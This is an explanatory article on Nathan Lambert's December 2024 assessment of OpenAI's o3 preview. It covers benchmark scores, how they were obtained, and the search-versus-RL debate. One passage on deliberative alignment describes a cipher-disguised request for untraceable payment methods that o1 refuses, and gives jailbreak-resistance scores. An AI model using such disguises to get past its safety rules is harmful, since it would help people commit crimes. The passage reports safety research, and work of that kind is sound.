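# Nathan Lambert on OpenAI's o3, "the grand finale of AI in 2024"

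## What did OpenAI announce in December 2024, and what did Lambert say about it?

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, previewed it on 20 December 2024, the last day of a series of product announcements called "12 Days of OpenAI". The series had opened with the full version of o1, o3's predecessor (the company skipped the name o2 over trademark concerns), and OpenAI lists the final day as "o3 preview & call for safety researchers". In a livestream of about twenty minutes, the company showed record scores on tests of mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles, but it did not release the model.

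The AI researcher Nathan Lambert published *OpenAI's o3* (2024) in his newsletter, Interconnects, the same day. He called o3 a step change as influential as the release of GPT-4, the 2023 OpenAI model that rival companies then worked to match. He wrote that nothing else in 2024 had produced that level of excitement. He meant partly that o3 was a surprise. A long lead-up had prepared people for o1, whereas the first press report of o3 that the software developer Simon Willison could point to in *Live blog* (2024) had appeared only the day before.

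Lambert wrote as a practitioner from outside OpenAI. He led post-training, the work of turning a raw language model into a useful one, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research organisation funded by the estate of Paul Allen. In AI Summer's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models* (2025), a podcast interview from three days before the preview, the hosts counted him among the few people who build cutting-edge language models and can talk freely about it. According to his own account in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 on microscopic machines, switched to AI almost at once, worked at the AI company Hugging Face from 2022 and joined Ai2 in October 2023. In autumn 2024 his team released Tülu 3, a post-training project whose paper introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". He had therefore just finished an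 open version of the kind of training he believed was behind o3, which gave him good grounds for recognising it but also a professional stake in concluding that it was the future.

Lambert left Ai2 in 2026. In a talk at Cornell University that November, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), he gave his title as executive director of Trillium Labs. He still writes Interconnects, where *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) describes Trillium as a new non-profit for post-training research.

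### Reasoning models and how to read their scores

Most of the o3 livestream consisted of results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare models.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the September announcement of o1, described applying large-scale RL to the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI reported that this training made o1 better at correcting its mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and changing approach when stuck.

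OpenAI's evidence was a pair of charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose with the amount of RL and with test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. Both charts had a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the computation, so steady gains required steeply increasing amounts of computation.

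A model can use more test-time compute by writing a longer chain of thought, or by answering the same question many times and taking the most common answer, a method called majority vote or consensus. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem five times and gives 42, 42, 17, 42 and 40. If 42 is correct, the model's single-attempt accuracy on that problem (pass@1) is 60%, and the majority vote (consensus@5) is correct. If 17 is correct, the majority vote is wrong, even though one attempt was right.

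The gap between the two measures can be large. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt per problem and 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts. But voting slightly lowered o1's score on the biology questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science problems, from 69.2% to 68.4%. Voting also does not make up for weak training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which lacks o1's reasoning training, rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% on AIME with a majority vote among 64 attempts.

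Lambert thought many readers had missed that solid bars in OpenAI's charts stood for single attempts and shading for majority votes. The livestream's AIME chart, as Willison copied it down, gave 56.7% for o1-preview and 83.3% for o1. Those match the majority-vote results from September; the single-attempt figures were 44.6% and 74.4%. Anyone who took the bars for single attempts overrated o1-preview by about twelve points and o1 by about nine.

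Lambert himself also got the terminology wrong in the emailed version of his post, using "pass@" for majority votes. By convention, pass@1024 counts a problem as solved if any one of 1,024 attempts is correct, which is a much easier test than requiring the most common answer to be correct. He corrected the notation and some typos the same day. He also added context to two mathematicians' remarks about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and took account of figures he had overlooked on how much text o3 had generated in the puzzle test. The edits did not change his main argument.

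### A preview without a product

| Date | What OpenAI did | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | Released o1-preview and reported results for o1 | ChatGPT users and selected developers |
| 20 December 2024 | Previewed o3 and o3-mini | Nobody in the general public; safety researchers could apply |
| 31 January 2025 | Released o3-mini | ChatGPT users, including free ones, and selected developers |
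| 16 April 2025 | Released o3 | Paying ChatGPT users and developers |

Neither Lambert nor his readers could try o3 when he wrote about it. OpenAI had titled the livestream "Early evals for OpenAI o3", and Willison guessed from this, with some disappointment, that there would be nothing to use. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* let safety and security researchers apply until 10 January 2025 to examine the coming models, and outside testing began with the smaller o3-mini. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) reported that OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked or when customers might get it.

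At the end of the stream, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a rough schedule, with o3-mini due around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after. OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini on schedule, on 31 January, and made it the first reasoning model open to free users of ChatGPT. The full o3 took longer than planned. OpenAI (2025) released a model called o3 eleven weeks after o3-mini, but it was not the version shown in the livestream, o3-preview, which never came out.

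Lambert had limited evidence for comparing o3 with GPT-4 on the day it was announced. People had been using GPT-4 for 21 months, and its influence was documented. For o3, he had OpenAI's charts and posts, and an account of the puzzle test by the organisation that runs it. He acknowledged that no detailed write-up of the model existed. His claim was a judgement about where the field was going, based on the scores.

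### The argument of the post

Lambert took o3 as proof against the view, which he attributed to "many astute observers", that AI had levelled off for a while. On that view, 2024 had been a year of consolidation in which several companies had built models about as good as GPT-4, and the remaining work was to find uses for them.

Lambert wrote in Interconnects that deep learning progresses when researchers find a rich area and then make one improvement after another in it. In his account, the first such area was pretraining on text from the internet, which was yielding fewer profitable gains, and OpenAI had found the next in RL combined with long chains of thought. He treated the slowdown in pretraining as common knowledge and gave no figures for it. He still thought pretraining mattered, since he suspected that o3 was built on a larger pretrained model than o1 was.

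The second half of the claim, that RL still had a long way to go, has held up well. In the April announcement, OpenAI reported that while developing o3 it had increased both training compute and the amount of reasoning per answer by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. OpenAI was describing its own product, but an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert showed in his Cornell talk, also supports the claim. It estimates that between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, but the shift is large enough that the trend would hold even if they were off by a wide margin.

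OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, a little over three months after it announced o1 on 12 September. Lambert gave this interval as much weight as o3's scores. He wrote that, whatever remained uncertain about o3, the "derivative of progress" (the rate at which models were improving) made it clear that this type of model was here to stay. Because the interval was so short, he also thought the simplest explanation of how o3 worked was that OpenAI had scaled up the o1 recipe without adding a separate search procedure. He expected the models to speed up AI research first and, as they became cheaper, to change the work of many software engineers.

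The three months between announcements are a loose measure of the pace of research, because a company chooses when to announce. Users waited seven months between the release of o1-preview and the release of o3. Still, Lambert was arguing against the view that 2024 was a year of consolidation, and two large jumps on hard benchmarks within one autumn were hard to reconcile with that view.

The post ends on RL more broadly, under the heading "2024: RL returns". Lambert quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had said in a video that day that the whole reason for scaling up language models was that they "weren't smart enough" for RLHF. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores answers using people's preferences between them. Most people in the field thought of it as a finishing touch on a model that pretraining had already made capable.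 Amodei's remark treated pretraining as preparation for RL, which Lambert found a far more expansive view than most practitioners held. He added that writing the post had convinced him that he needed to train a reasoning model himself in 2025. He later wrote in *Farewell Ai2* that his team had been too slow to react to such models that year, even though Tülu 3 had used similar methods.

### Does better reasoning pay off where answers cannot be checked?

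Lambert left open one question that he called much bigger than the rest: "Can enhanced reasoning abilities deliver value outside of verifiable domains?" A verifiable domain is a field such as mathematics or coding where a computer can check an answer. RL needs a score for every attempt, and in these fields the score is easy to produce and hard to dispute. A program can compare a number with the answer key or run code against tests, but there is no such key for legal advice or a short story.

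There was already some reason for doubt. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that human trainers comparing anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. Lambert replied to the doubters that it was still early, since people had not had time to find uses for these models and the public had no access to the RL methods that might extend them to other fields. OpenAI had in fact offered some early access on the second day of its December event, through a research programme for customising its reasoning models with RL. But it recommended the programme for tasks that are easy to grade against a correct answer, so the programme did not answer Lambert's question.

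He found some of the first positive evidence in another publication of the same day, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). Deliberative alignment trains a reasoning model to follow written safety rules by reasoning about them, without needing answers written by people. OpenAI began with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It then prompted a model with safety-related requests and the relevant rules, and collected chains of thought that referred to those rules. Next it deleted the rules from the prompts and trained on the resulting data, so that the model learned to recall the rules unaided. In a final round of RL, a second model with access to the rules scored the answers.

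In OpenAI's example, a user asks for payment methods the police cannot trace and disguises the request with a simple letter-substitution cipher. o1 decodes the message in its chain of thought, works out that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the policy on illegal activity and refuses.

A safety test has to measure whether a model answers harmless requests as well as whether it avoids harm, because a model that refused every request would be harmless but useless. On the chart from the livestream, as Willison read it, o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on both measures. It scored roughly 0.9 against 0.4 for resisting attempts to get round its rules, and about 0.93 against 0.885 for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. The earlier o1-preview did better than either on the second measure, at about 0.975.

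Lambert did not explain why he counted this as evidence, but the reason is fairly clear. There is no answer key for whether a request is a disguised attempt at a crime. The training score came from another model's judgement, and reasoning still seemed to help. The evidence was thin, though. The results were for o1, not o3, and OpenAI was testing its own model. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o also cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of teaching the rules directly, because o1 differs in both. Safety policy is also a favourable case, because a grader can consult a written rulebook, and there is none for good prose or sound business judgement.

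Within weeks, Lambert predicted in Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* that the new models would spread beyond code and mathematics, where they had first succeeded. By November 2026, the central technique of deliberative alignment, using a language model as the grader, had become ordinary. Lambert told his Cornell audience that modern RL relies heavily on such graders in domains where answers cannot be checked, and he listed them among the reasons RL at the leading companies uses so much computing power. Companies would be unlikely to use that much computing power without some benefit, but this doesn't show how the gains compare with those in mathematics and code.

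## How strong was the evidence in the three headline scores?

Lambert based his claim of a step change mainly on o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1 (a set of grid puzzles), FrontierMath, and contests from the programming website Codeforces. A computer can grade all three tests, so the doubts were mostly about how many attempts o3 had at each question, what it had trained on, and who had run the test. Because OpenAI never released o3-preview, most later checks used the model it released as o3.

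### ARC-AGI-1

The AI researcher François Chollet created ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a system can work out something new from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple puzzle in which the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid containing several. An answer counts only if every cell is right. People see the grids as pictures, but language models usually receive them as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

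ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, ran its own tests of o3-preview. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gives results for 400 public puzzles and a "semi-private" set of 100 unpublished ones. A sample is one complete attempt at a puzzle.

| Puzzles | Score with 6 samples each | Score with 1,024 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private set (100) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
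| Public set (400) | 82.8% | 91.5% |

OpenAI's scores had risen in steps since GPT-4o's 5%, so comparing o3 with GPT-4o alone makes the jump look more sudden than it was. In Interconnects, Lambert reproduced a list from Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, in which o1-preview scored 21%, o1 scored 32% at its high setting, and o1 pro, which uses more computation, scored about 50%. With six samples, o3-preview was about 26 points above OpenAI's best earlier result. Purpose-built programs had also improved. According to Beger and colleagues, the best entry in ARC Prize's 2024 competition scored about 54% on the competition's private puzzles, and people averaged 64% on the public set.

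Lambert called o3 the first model to pass the competition's 85% threshold, but noted that it did so on the public set, not the test set. This understated the result, because o3-preview also passed 85% on the semi-private set with 1,024 samples. It did not take the competition's own test, which uses a separate set of 100 fully private puzzles.

OpenAI could not have claimed the $600,000 grand prize, which was for an efficient, open-source solution. Its o3 model was closed, and scoring above 85% took far more computation than the rules allowed. The six-sample run did fit within the $10,000 limit of a separate public leaderboard, where it took first place.

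ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" in its charts because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. Those puzzles are separate from the ones in the table, and the best competition entry had also used a specially trained language model, so the training was not cheating. But it makes the comparison with OpenAI's general-purpose models harder to interpret. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training and could not tell how much the training had helped.

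The closest thing to such a test came in April 2025. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the earliest answers tended to be for easier puzzles.

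According to OpenAI, the released o3 could take images as input, had less test-time compute available than o3-preview, and had extra training for chat and other product uses. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI-1, although its training data probably included some of the public puzzles from the web. With these changes combined, nobody outside OpenAI can say which of them caused the fall from 75.7% to 53%. Still, 53% was well above o1's 32%, though only about level with o1 pro, and this time direct training on the puzzles could not explain the gain over o1.

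A correct grid also does not prove that a model found the rule the puzzle's designer intended. Beger and colleagues examined this on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format, by asking models to state their rule along with their answer. The released o3, at medium effort and with access to Python, got 75.6% of the grids right when it received them as text, against 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people.

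In one puzzle, the task was to find the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the digits that occurred least often and taking the second smallest. This method gave the right answer, but the digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so it could fail if someone renumbered them.

The comparison with people is less secure than the two percentages suggest. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those rules had missed the intended idea, the human figure would have been about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, while o3 saw them as digits, which lend themselves to numerical shortcuts. The study used easier puzzles and the released o3, so its 27% figure does not show how much to lower o3-preview's scores.

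Smaller, openly available models show a related weakness. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model got 63% of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that has fully learned a rule should rarely fail on the ninth grid after solving eight. A test with only one or two grids per puzzle may therefore overstate how many rules a model has learned. That would apply to ARC-AGI-1 scores in general, not just o3's.

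### FrontierMath

FrontierMath was six weeks old when OpenAI previewed o3. The research institute Epoch AI had introduced the benchmark in November 2024, with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. The problems are unpublished, and each has an exact answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve.

On the livestream, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every available model scored below 2%, while o3 could exceed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a TechCrunch report that BusinessGhana republished. Lambert called this a step change. He quoted Fields Medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers to convey how hard the problems were. Tao had expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least". In his same-day edit, Lambert explained that both men had been commenting on the hardest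 part of the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the benchmark's first three tiers of problems as roughly undergraduate, graduate and research level. In the November 2024 version, they made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the problems. The headline score came without a breakdown by tier, so o3 could in principle have reached 25% by solving every undergraduate-level problem and nothing else. Even in that case, the improvement was large, because a model that scored 2% overall must have failed more than nine in ten of the undergraduate-level problems.

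FrontierMath's "undergraduate level" problems are harder than ordinary homework. When Epoch AI gave eight teams of strong mathematics students and specialists 4.5 hours to solve 23 FrontierMath problems, the average team solved 19%. That selection was harder than the full benchmark because 70% of it was at research level. Epoch estimated the human baseline for the full benchmark at 30% to 50%.

FrontierMath's answer format limits what its scores can show about mathematical research. The post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that contests with short, checkable answers usually call for different skills from contests that require proofs. A solver can sometimes reach the right number without being able to prove it is right.

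#### OpenAI's role in the benchmark

OpenAI had funded the test on which it announced a record. The Decoder reported that this funding became public only on 20 December, the day of the preview. A month later, Fortune (2025) described "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them.

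None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The Decoder wrote that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on the held-out problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, solved 52% of the problems in the first three tiers whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of those Epoch had held out. On a later, harder fourth tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results make a large unfair advantage less likely in general, but they don't show whether o3-preview had one.

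#### From 25% to 10%

The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold (the software and tools around a model), more test-time compute, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's December figure was for a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer one with 290.

The newer version was harder because research-level problems had gone from 25% to 40% of the total, but that change alone could not have produced the drop. Even if o3-preview had solved no research-level problems, it would have solved a third of the rest, and the new mix would have lowered its score only from 25% to 20%, as long as the problems within each tier stayed about equally hard. Most of the gap must have come from the model, the computation or the scaffold. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said that the company had optimised the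 released model for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology. TechCrunch also noted that OpenAI's December results had included a lower-bound score close to what Epoch found.

In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across all four tiers. Models all scored higher on the new version, and their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors had evidently lowered scores, so they more likely made o3-preview's 25% too low than too high.

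FrontierMath is now nearly exhausted as a test. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on the corrected fourth tier. That tier has 41 unpublished problems, so the model missed about one.

### Codeforces

Codeforces holds live programming contests and rates competitors much as chess does. A competitor rated 400 points above another has about ten-to-one odds of finishing ahead. Lambert reported that o3 reached 2727 using a consensus vote over an undisclosed number of samples. That rating put it roughly among the top 200 people in the world.

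Two months later, OpenAI described its method in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which gives an early version of o3 an almost identical rating of 2724. The model wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function, rather than a vote, ranked them. OpenAI then allowed up to ten submissions and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed every test.

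OpenAI simulated 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the model's training data, and also searched that data to check for the contest problems. On the same scale, OpenAI rated GPT-4o at 808 and o1 at 1673. Taken literally, the gap between o1 and o3 means that o1 would finish ahead of o3 in about one contest in 400. The comparison may somewhat overstate o3's lead, because OpenAI gave the details of sampling and ranking only for o3.

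The problem-by-problem results allow an estimate of how much the extra attempts helped. With one program per problem, o3 would have solved an average of about 46 of the 102 problems in the 12 contests. Submitting ten randomly chosen programs per problem would have raised that to about 62, and submitting the ten that the scoring function ranked highest solved 73. On one problem of moderate difficulty, only nine of the 1,162 programs worked, but the fourth submission was one of them. A user who asked for a single program would have seen considerably weaker performance than the rating implied.

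OpenAI gave o3 an advantage by letting it try again after failing the full tests, whereas human competitors see only preliminary test results during a contest. But OpenAI scored o3 as if it had taken the typical human time on each problem it solved, and estimated that o3's real speed would have earned a higher rating. The very best human competitors, who solved more than 85% of the problems, remained much stronger.

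In the livestream's other coding result, o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, about 23 points above o1. The benchmark is a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

### How much of the "step change" holds up?

The claim that o3 was far better than o1 at problems with checkable answers is well supported, even without the most expensive runs. The released o3 used less computation and was not trained directly on the puzzles, but it still beat o1 by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1. Its 10% on FrontierMath was five times the record from before the preview. The Codeforces result comes from OpenAI alone, but the contests were new to the model, and the company published enough detail for others to see how it arrived at the rating.

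The exact scores deserve less weight, especially the 25% on FrontierMath. OpenAI ran that test itself, on problems it owned and with settings it did not describe, and the only outside check was on a different model. The scores were also a poor guide to the product people received in April. Lambert had partly allowed for this, since he expected it would be a long time before ordinary users got computation on the scale of the 1,024-sample runs.

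Later models caught up with o3 fairly quickly. The best FrontierMath score for 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, eleven points above o3-preview's best result on the semi-private set.

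## How did o3 reach its scores, and what did Lambert expect to follow?

OpenAI previewed o3 without explaining how it worked, so outsiders had to infer this from costs, sample counts and charts. François Chollet and Nathan Lambert both did so with the ARC-AGI-1 results and reached different conclusions. How o3 worked also affected what people should expect next. If it used an elaborate search procedure, rivals might take a long time to reproduce it. But if OpenAI had only scaled up the training it used for o1, it could do so again, and others could copy it.

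### Search, or one model run many times?

Writing for ARC Prize, Chollet argued that an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs learned from human text, and that a prompt retrieves one and runs it. In his view, this fails on an unfamiliar puzzle, which needs a new combination of programs. He proposed, while saying he was speculating, that o3 found such combinations by searching over possible chains of thought, with a second model evaluating which were promising. He compared this to the tree search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which scores possible moves and explores the best ones further. Such a search, including its dead ends, would explain why one puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

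Lambert called the comparison with AlphaZero misguided but understandable. In Interconnects, he argued that o3 was a single language model, trained with more RL than o1, that wrote each chain of thought straight through. To get the highest scores, OpenAI ran it many times on each puzzle and took a majority vote. He saw no evidence "other than hearsay" that OpenAI had added tree search.

Three months earlier, Lambert had assumed much the same about o1 as Chollet now did about o3. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, he guessed that o1 wrote several candidates for each step of its reasoning and rated them before continuing. He based this partly on price. He thought o1 was no larger than GPT-4o, yet it cost far more to run, so something other than size had to explain the extra computation. He also doubted that a model could recover from its own mistakes without something to grade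 its steps.

Lambert withdrew this account on 4 December, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), and explained how RL alone could produce the same behaviour. OpenAI would train the model on many problems with checkable answers and reward it for correct final answers. When an answer was wrong, another model could find where the reasoning had failed and write a better next step. With enough training, the model would learn to check its work and change approach within a single chain of thought. He had seen a small version of this in his Tülu 3 project. When his team left the RL running well past the useful point, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer.

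He also needed another explanation for OpenAI's chart showing o1's accuracy rising with test-time compute, because the chart had looked to him like evidence of an adjustable search. He suggested that OpenAI could have run the model many times on each problem, sorted the answers by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. This only works if every group covers a similar mix of problems, because hard problems tend to produce long answers. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model's longer answers were more often wrong.

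OpenAI's own descriptions support Lambert on the main point. On the day of the preview, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese called o1 "just" a language model trained with RL and said that o3 came from scaling up that RL. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compares o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's engineers designed an elaborate procedure in which o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and software grouped the ones that behaved alike, ranked the groups and chose what to submit. With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points under the contest's rules.

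A later o3 checkpoint scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It generated 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI used a much cruder filter, submitting the 50 that had taken the most test-time compute. The model had also learned to check its work in a way nobody had designed, often writing a slow, simple program for a problem and comparing the results with those of its faster one. Lambert had argued that RL could produce this kind of behaviour.

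Chollet was also partly right, because the scoring function behind o3's Codeforces rating was a kind of evaluator. However, it ranked finished programs and did not guide the reasoning that produced them. OpenAI's paper is about programming, so it doesn't establish how the company chose one grid from 1,024 attempts at a puzzle.

### What the token counts show

Lambert tried to work out from the cost of the puzzle test how o3 had done it. He read about $5,000 per puzzle off ARC Prize's chart for the 1,024-sample run and assumed that o3 cost the same as o1, $60 per million output tokens. That gives about 83 million tokens per puzzle, which he rounded to 80 million. Spread over 1,024 samples, 80 million tokens is about 78,000 each, less than the chains of 100,000 or more that Lambert had already credited to o1. People had suspected an unusual search method because no model at the time could write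 a single answer of 80 million tokens.

ARC Prize had also published token counts, so readers can check this without guessing a price. The last column below is the listed cost divided by the number of tokens.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Listed cost | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 33.5 million | about 56,000 | $2,680 | $80 |
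| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 | $456,000 | $80 |
| Public (400) | 6 | 111 million | about 46,000 | $66,772 | about $600 |
| Public (400) | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | about 23,000 | $760,000 | $80 |

On the semi-private set, both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample. Total tokens rose in proportion to the number of samples, as they would if OpenAI had run the same model more times in parallel. A search that went deeper with a larger budget would probably not have produced such similar averages. Lambert's estimate was higher mainly because he had rounded up the cost. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives the original cost as $3,400 per puzzle, for 57 million tokens.

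The match does not rule out search, though. Each sample could have included its own small search, with the abandoned branches counted in its 56,000 tokens, and an evaluator could have picked the final answer. In the same analysis, ARC Prize described o3-preview's method as "search + sampling", but acknowledged that its account of OpenAI's closed models was speculative.

The token counts from the public set fit Lambert's account less well. Samples averaged 46,000 tokens in the smaller run and half that in the larger one, although both runs used the same 400 puzzles. Chance is very unlikely to explain a twofold difference across 2,400 samples, so either OpenAI changed a setting or one of the totals is wrong.

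The timing is also odd. ARC Prize lists 1.3 minutes per puzzle for the six-sample semi-private run. If that was the actual wait, o3 would have had to generate a single chain of 56,000 tokens at more than 700 tokens a second, much faster than OpenAI's public models ran at the time. Each sample may have consisted of several shorter streams, or the 1.3 minutes may be an average over puzzles that ran at the same time.

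The costs need more caution than the token counts because ARC Prize has repriced its table twice. It switched to o1-pro's price in March 2025 and to o3-pro's price, $80 per million tokens, in December 2025. The $66,772 listed for the six-sample public run still appears to use o1-pro's price. At o3-pro's price, the run would cost about $8,900. ARC Prize originally listed it at $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens.

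ARC Prize returned to the question after testing the released o3. The model scored 53%, which ARC Prize found hard to explain by standard chain-of-thought methods because those had tended to level off at around 30%. It suggested that OpenAI might be using advanced sampling, but called this speculative too. The 30% ceiling came from earlier models, so it is weak evidence of what a single chain of thought could do after much more RL.

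Chollet's later account is closer to Lambert's. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a chain of thought as a program written in natural language. They argue that a longer chain gives a model more room to explore and check its ideas. On one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while its Deep Think mode used 138,000. On this view, much of what Chollet had called search can happen inside the text that a single model writes.

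Procedures outside the model can still help. Chollet and colleagues tested software from the company Poetiq that makes Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly. The software raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. This doesn't contradict Lambert, who argued only that o3 had not needed such a procedure.

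### Did o3 have a larger base model?

Lambert suspected, because of o3's cost, that it had a larger base model (the pretrained model to which OpenAI applied RL). Computing costs in the livestream charts rose steeply from o1 to o3, and he thought a base model two to five times larger would explain ARC Prize's prices. He wondered whether the base model was Orion, which he described as OpenAI's internal name for the future GPT-5, or whether OpenAI had only used Orion to help train o3.

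The prices were poor evidence for this. ARC Prize's original figures work out to the same price per token as o1, so the high cost per puzzle came from the number of tokens. But the price was only an estimate, so it cannot show that the base model was the same size either.

Orion turned out to be GPT-4.5. Sam Altman said so in a February 2025 post that Willison (2025) quoted, and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported its launch on 27 February. OpenAI could in principle have trained o3 from Orion before releasing Orion itself, but most of the later evidence points to a smaller base:

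- *What is o3's base model?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that o3-mini's knowledge ends in late 2023, like that of GPT-4o and o1. This is indirect, since o3-mini is a different and smaller model.
- AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* compared knowledge cutoffs and prices across OpenAI's models. The forecasting group's best guess was that o3-preview came from GPT-4o and the released o3 from the newer GPT-4.1. It thought GPT-4.5 less likely but was not confident.
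- Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report for SemiAnalysis that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series.

The question is unresolved because these sources disagree about the released o3 and OpenAI keeps the lineage of its models secret. The evidence leans against a much larger base for o3-preview. Orion may still have helped during training, as Lambert suggested, because a company can use its strongest model to produce training data for another.

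If o3-preview did start from GPT-4o, Lambert's guess was wrong, but his main argument would be stronger, because more of the improvement over o1 would have come from RL and less from pretraining.

### Repeating, copying and cheapening the recipe

Lambert based his forecasts on his view that o3 was simple. He expected that OpenAI could soon scale up the same recipe again, that other companies could work out how to follow it, and that the models would become cheaper to run, as earlier models had.

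OpenAI did move quickly, releasing o4-mini alongside o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Kourabi and Patel attribute 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models entirely to RL and other post-training. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were also reporting ARC-AGI scores for their models.

Progress in late 2024 was fast partly because RL compute had started small, and Lambert did not discuss the limit on its growth. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that if companies kept multiplying RL compute by ten every few months, as OpenAI had done from o1 to o3, RL would use as much compute as the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

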